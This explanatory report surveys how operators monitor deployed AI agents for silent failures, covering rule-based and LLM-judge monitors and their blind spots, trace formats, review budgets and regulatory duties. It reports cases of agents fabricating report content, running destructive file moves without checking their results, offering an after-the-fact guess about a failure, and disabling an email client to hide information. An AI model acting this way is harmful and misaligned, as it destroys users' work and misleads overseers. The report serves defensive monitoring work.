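Partway through his study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether his automated checks could have prevented them or warned of them. The checks in place before each incident would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. He judged that the checks added afterwards would be at least half effective against a repeat of 13 of the incidents.

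The zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems, because the study excluded failures that a check had reported in time. A more informative result is that 12 of the 15 failures involved a kind of problem nobody had thought to check for. The 13 is an assessment by the people who wrote the new checks, not a count of repeat failures that those checks stopped.

Of the 827 checks, 67 (about 8%) had never tested anything. The program that ran the checks read their code from one field of a configuration file, but these 67 stored it in a field with a different name. For each of them, the program ran empty code, encountered no error and recorded a pass. This continued for months.

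Wu discovered the problem through a practice he calls sabotage validation. After adding a check, the operators create the fault it should detect, confirm that the check fails, and then undo the damage. One new check kept passing despite the sabotage, which led them to the empty checks.

The shop could do this on a test copy of its systems by inserting a message reporting an $84 refund that has no matching payment in the ledger. The test should include delivery of the alarm to the engineer on call, because the alarm can get lost after the check has worked. Wu describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed one, another program logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service was running again.

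The sabotage also has to resemble what the real system produces. Wu later found that an alert meant to detect a complete loss of the language models searched for a phrase the monitored program had never written. The alert's unit test passed because the test supplied the phrase.

Researchers can make the same kind of mistake. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what* describes a script meant to confirm a pattern in an agent's failures. The script looked for the pattern only in runs already labeled as silent failures, and could only print 100%. The author then rewrote it to label every run, which made a different result possible, and the pattern still held in 17 of 17 silent failures.

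### An automated reader

A successful sabotage test shows that a check can detect one particular fault, but not how many others it would miss, as Wu found when he tried to automate the work of the person who reads the output.

Wu's monitor begins with five rules drawn from past incidents. One checks for error codes in text meant for the owner, and another checks for confident wording about weak sources. If a rule fires, an LLM judge reads the text and must quote its evidence word for word. Ordinary code then discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text. He added this requirement after an early version read only the first 2,000 characters of a report and wrongly flagged the report as cut off.

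In an offline test of the rules alone, the monitor caught all six known fabrications and flagged none of four good reports. Each of the six was missed when the relevant rule was disabled, so no rule was redundant. But the rules caught none of four new fabrications, such as an invented conference acceptance, that contained no error codes or other familiar signs.

Of 24 incidents that Wu labeled, 16 left no text for the monitor to read, so it would have missed them however well it read. These included missed deployments and programs that stopped without notice. Of the other eight, three were fully visible in the text and five were partly visible.

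Wu ran the monitor for 26 days without letting it affect anything, and it raised no alarms. He then allowed it to change quality scores and send alerts. He had already written down how he would judge the next period, to avoid explaining away an awkward result. The monitor raised no alarms in the 12 days it recorded, so Wu reports its precision for that period as undefined rather than 100%.

A monitor may raise no alarm because nothing went wrong or because it missed a failure. On August 18, the owner noticed that a nightly report had invented one credibility label and overstated the reliability of a social media source. The monitor's five rules could not detect either error, so Wu added a sixth the same day. By October 5, the monitor had produced 56 more daily records, still without an alarm.

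The monitor also failed silently ten times during its development and first deployment. On the first day its verdicts were supposed to affect quality scores, for example, the software added them after it had prepared the scoring request. Reports showed the verdicts as affecting the scores, but the monitor had not changed them.

### Files that overwrote each other

Some failures do their damage immediately, so even quick detection comes too late. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, to move files from his coding experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and all but one of the files were lost. Slashdot explains that each file was renamed to the missing folder's name, overwriting the previous file.

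Gupta noticed the problem when he couldn't find the folder. The agent then told him that the command to create it had "likely failed silently", according to *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025), a copy of a Mashable report. This was the agent's guess after the event. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* reports that Gupta's original post was deleted, which makes the details harder to verify.

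A rule about which folders the agent could use would not have helped, because Gupta had asked for the move. A rule against overwriting existing files would have blocked the second move and preserved all the files. The job would still have been unfinished, and the harness would have needed to check that the folder existed before moving anything to explain why.

A user of Cursor, another coding tool, reports a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a renaming script that relied on a feature of the bash shell but ran it in zsh. The script gave every file the same new name, so only one of about 883 images remained. The rule against overwriting would have prevented this too. In their reply, Cursor's staff recommended a dry run, which would also have prevented the loss if someone had checked the new names for duplicates.

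Neither agent confirmed the result of its commands before it was too late. *Agents of Chaos* describes a similar case, in which an agent without a tool for deleting emails disabled its email client to protect a secret, but didn't properly verify that the information was gone.

### Poor search results and stale data

A permission rule can also stop an agent from using a tool on inputs the tool is known to mishandle. Takase's agents had a web tool that couldn't read some PDF files and invented their contents from the title. Written warnings failed three times. The business then blocked the tool from opening PDF addresses, which ended the problem. The rule worked because risky requests could be identified by their address before the call. It also blocked any PDFs the tool could have read correctly.

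Poor search results are harder to block. Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI* describes a system in which one agent argues for a technical proposal, another argues against it, and a third writes a balanced analysis of both arguments. The agent arguing for the proposal found three or four useful facts with each search. The opposing agent used different search terms and got a single generic result. The third agent gave more weight to the better-sourced argument, and every step in the log had the status "ok".

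The developer noticed that the analyses were lopsided and found the cause by reading the tool results one by one. The account doesn't explain why the analyses argued against the proposal too often, when weak results for the opposing agent should have pushed them the other way. Sentry sells software for this kind of inspection, so it has a commercial interest in the lesson.

All three agents acted within their permissions. A rule requiring each argument to cite at least three sources before the third agent receives it would have stopped this analysis. But three irrelevant sources would also satisfy the rule, so somebody would still have to judge whether the sources supported the argument.

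The case with the longest silence outside Wu's system involved outdated data, not a wrong action that a rule could have blocked. SaaStr's *You Can't Train an AI Agent and Then Just Go Away*, a first-hand account from 2026, describes how a bug in a vendor's platform gradually stopped one of the company's almost 30 agents from taking in new data. The agent kept answering from old information for about four months, and neither SaaStr nor the vendor received an alert. People at SaaStr had stopped checking the agent because it worked well and wasn't directly tied to revenue. They eventually noticed that it didn't seem to know about recent material, and the vendor fixed the bug the day they reported it.

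SaaStr now recommends comparing the amount of data an agent takes in each day with its normal level. It also suggests regularly asking the agent questions whose current answers the operator knows. The volume check could have raised an alarm when intake first fell, while the answers still looked current. The questions would catch a different fault, in which the agent receives the usual amount of data but the data is old.

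## Surveys and official guidance: how operators monitor agents and what it costs

The incident records come from a few operators who chose to publish them. To find out what other operators do, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025).

### What operators say they do

The researchers recruited survey respondents through a summit, a meetup and an online course on agents, as well as professional networks such as LinkedIn and Discord. They received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 people with such agents answered the question about how they evaluate them, which allowed more than one method.

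| Method | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 74% | 57% to 86% |
| LLM judge | 52% | 35% to 68% |
| Rules in ordinary code | 42% | 26% to 59% |

The intervals are wide and assume random sampling, which the survey did not use. Pan and colleagues say respondents probably skew toward their own professional networks, and they don't present the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

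According to the summary, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose more than one answer, so the figure shows only that these operators use it. The category also includes checks by end users, so an operator that waits for customers to complain might count as using human review.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), another study of practitioners, similarly found that participants want automated evaluation but rely heavily on developers' intuition, user feedback and expert assessment.

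Neither result shows how many runs people read or how many failures they miss, and vendor surveys don't either. TechIntelPro's *Monte Carlo Launches Agent Observability for AI Reliability* (2026) reports that 73% of enterprises won't release an agent without monitoring and alerts. The figure comes from Monte Carlo, which sells such monitoring, and it measures what enterprises intend to do.

Many of the teams interviewed limit what the agent does before a person sees the result. One team's agent suggests repairs to live systems, and engineers carry them out. In the survey, 68% of 60 respondents said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. These limits give someone a chance to notice a mistake, but they also reduce the time the agent saves.

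Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers, so they couldn't run the before-and-after comparison that would reveal a degraded model. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Feedback can be slow. For example, a team whose agent prepares insurance approvals learns of some errors only when they cause financial losses or delay a patient's approval.

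### When people and judges work together

All the interviewed teams that use an LLM judge also use human reviewers. The judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts read the low-scoring ones along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample can catch false successes, which may well get high scores.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares LLM judges, people and the two together on agents in actual business use. For one agent, precision (the share of runs called complete that really were complete) was 66.7% for the LLM judge, 51.3% for people and 71.4% for both together. The published percentages are consistent with 78 runs, 26 of them complete, which makes it possible to calculate the errors.

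| | Judge alone | People alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete runs accepted (of 52) | 7 | 18 | 8 |
| Complete runs rejected (of 26) | 12 | 7 | 6 |

The judge and human reviewers together had the highest overall accuracy, 82.1%. But on silent failures (the first row), the judge alone did about as well. Human reviewers alone accepted about a third of the incomplete runs, so an operator shouldn't treat one reviewer's verdict as ground truth.

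The sample is small, the results have no confidence intervals, and the reference answers also came from human reviewers. Two thirds of the runs were incomplete, a higher share than a business would see if its agent usually succeeded.

### What a trace records

Reviewers and judges need a record of what the agent did. Engineers call the record of one run a trace. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and its start and end times. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names for the contents of spans so that different monitoring products can read them.

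OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include the agent's name and version, the model requested, the model that replied, settings such as the maximum reply length, the number of tokens used, and the reason the model stopped. A span gets an error type only if the operation ended in an error.

When the shop's agent refunds the kettle instead of the blender, the trace contains several model calls, an order lookup and a refund, all without errors. A correct refund for the blender produces the same pattern. The messages would distinguish the two, but recording them is optional and off by default. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information.

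With message recording on, a reader could spot the kettle refund and a program could spot the missing refund, but the short list would still look complete.

A trace is also little help in detecting a degraded model. The two model fields may differ if the provider openly switches the shop to a newer version, but both can stay the same if the provider serves the same model at lower precision or has a bug in its software.

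Version 1.38 of the conventions added an event for evaluation results, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises customers to attach these events to the relevant spans. But another monitor has to produce the results, and an LLM judge's "pass" can be recorded in this format even if it is wrong.

The format is unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by August 21. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies, civil society groups and universities, says in a summary of its report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that today's agent frameworks don't consistently generate the records enterprises need.

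### Why monitoring is hard to scale

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that the infrastructure for monitoring large numbers of agents isn't yet mature. They consider this urgent because agents increasingly act instead of only reading. By their account, tools that edit files, run code or make transactions rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

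Their main example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They say that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical, but they give no figure for the cost. A rough calculation suggests that it depends on the length of the runs. Each model call usually includes the whole conversation so far. If each step adds k kilobytes of text and the log saves the full input every time, a run of n steps takes up

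kn(n + 1) / 2 kilobytes.

If each step adds 5 kilobytes and the log saves the full history again at every step, a ten-step run takes 275 kilobytes. At 10,000 runs a day, that is less than 3 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Runs of 100 steps would produce about 250 gigabytes a day, or 5 gigabytes if each message were saved only once. For the short runs that most of Pan and colleagues' respondents describe, protecting customers' private data is probably a bigger problem than storing it.

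Srikumar and Nguyen also point out that no single company holds all the data. The shop's harness records tool calls, but the model's provider knows which server answered, the payment company keeps the ledger, and the courier knows what the parcel weighed. The shop can check a refund against the ledger only if the payment company gives it access.

Using AI to monitor the agent adds computing costs. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations. The classifiers at first added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic later cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the light check flagged.

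Those figures come from a different task, so they don't show what it would cost to look for wrong refunds. The two-stage design also can't catch failures that the first stage misses. If the first stage flags 60% of silent failures and the second confirms 90% of those, the system catches only 54%.

Monitoring also requires people to review the alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centers, who face thousands of alerts a day, experience burnout. This is a reasonable warning about sending every suspicious run to a small team, though the figure doesn't measure how many real alerts staff miss.

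Their short-term advice is to log less detail and to monitor high-stakes agents more closely. They mention that network engineers often record only one in 1,000 packets. This works for estimating traffic, but if the shop recorded only one refund conversation in 1,000, it would overlook nearly all the missing refunds. The shop should therefore compare every payment message with the ledger before it discards any details.

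### A review budget

Reviewers' time limits how many runs they can read. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 runs a day and a reviewer reads a random 1% of them. At five minutes each, those 100 runs take 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is more than a full working day. Reading all 10,000 would take over 830 hours a day.

If 2% of 10,000 daily runs fail silently, a random sample of 100 runs contains two of the 200 failures on average, and on about 13% of days it contains none. Sampling is therefore much better for measuring the failure rate than for finding individual failures. After 30 days, a reviewer has read 3,000 runs and can estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point, provided she recognizes the failures she reads.

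A rare but costly mistake can go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds five clearance jackets a day, at $140 each. The reviewer would come across the first one after about 20 days on average, after the shop had lost $14,000. If she recognized only 65% of failures, the rate for people working alone in the 78-run comparison, the average wait would rise to about 31 days.

She can find more failures by using alarms to choose which runs to read. The monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would raise 650 alarms a day on this traffic, and about a quarter would be real failures. If she read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs a day, she would see about 12 failures a day among the flagged runs and about one every five days among the others.

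She still needs to read unflagged runs, because only they can show what the monitor misses. But in a month of reading she would find only about six missed failures, too few to estimate the monitor's recall precisely. An LLM classifier or word-counting program that ranks runs by suspicion has the same limitation.

### Which agents to monitor most

An operator with several agents also has to divide this time among them. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes three factors for deciding which agents most need automated monitoring that can stop a run or call a person. The third, "affordances", is what the agent's design allows it to do.

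| Factor | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive data, tasks that affect health | Scheduling, summaries |
| Reversibility | Payments, deleted records, sent messages | Work in a test environment |
| Affordances | Free choice of tools, memory across sessions | Fixed tools and steps |

By these criteria, the shop's agent needs close monitoring even though no single refund reaches $500. It handles personal and financial data, and its payments and messages are hard to undo. The proposal also recommends checks before and during an action, and across several steps, since no single check catches everything. Srikumar co-wrote the proposal, so her later article isn't independent support for ranking agents by risk.

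The three factors leave out how likely someone is to notice a failure. An operator who ranked agents by stakes might have given little attention to SaaStr's agent, whose stale answers went unnoticed for months. The regular test questions that SaaStr now recommends would suit such low-stakes agents, because asking them takes much less time than reading runs.

### What official documents ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has described the difficulties of monitoring but has not set any requirements. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with government staff, companies and researchers. The participants' comments show what practitioners found difficult, but not how common each difficulty is.

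Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, so it covers a wrong refund that breaks no permission rule. Operational monitoring covers only the service's infrastructure.

For functionality, the document lists many of the obstacles the shop would face. Operators often lack ground truth, or find it expensive and slow to get. They also need a performance baseline and a threshold for action. One participant said it was unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. Another expected customers to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, so the surveys would miss everyone who received too much money.

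The relevant duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These generally include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not a shop's refund agent.

- Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by detecting anomalies and overriding the output.
- Article 26 requires organizations that use them to assign competent people to this oversight, monitor the system according to its instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months.
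- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law delayed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

These duties are broad enough to cover wrong output that a system was permitted to produce, because poor performance counts whether or not it breaks an access rule. But the three articles don't specify how many decisions a person must check, or require a comparison with an independent record. The six-month minimum for logs is useful because the longest silent failure Wu documented lasted about five months. An operator that kept its logs for only 30 days could not have traced most of the damage.
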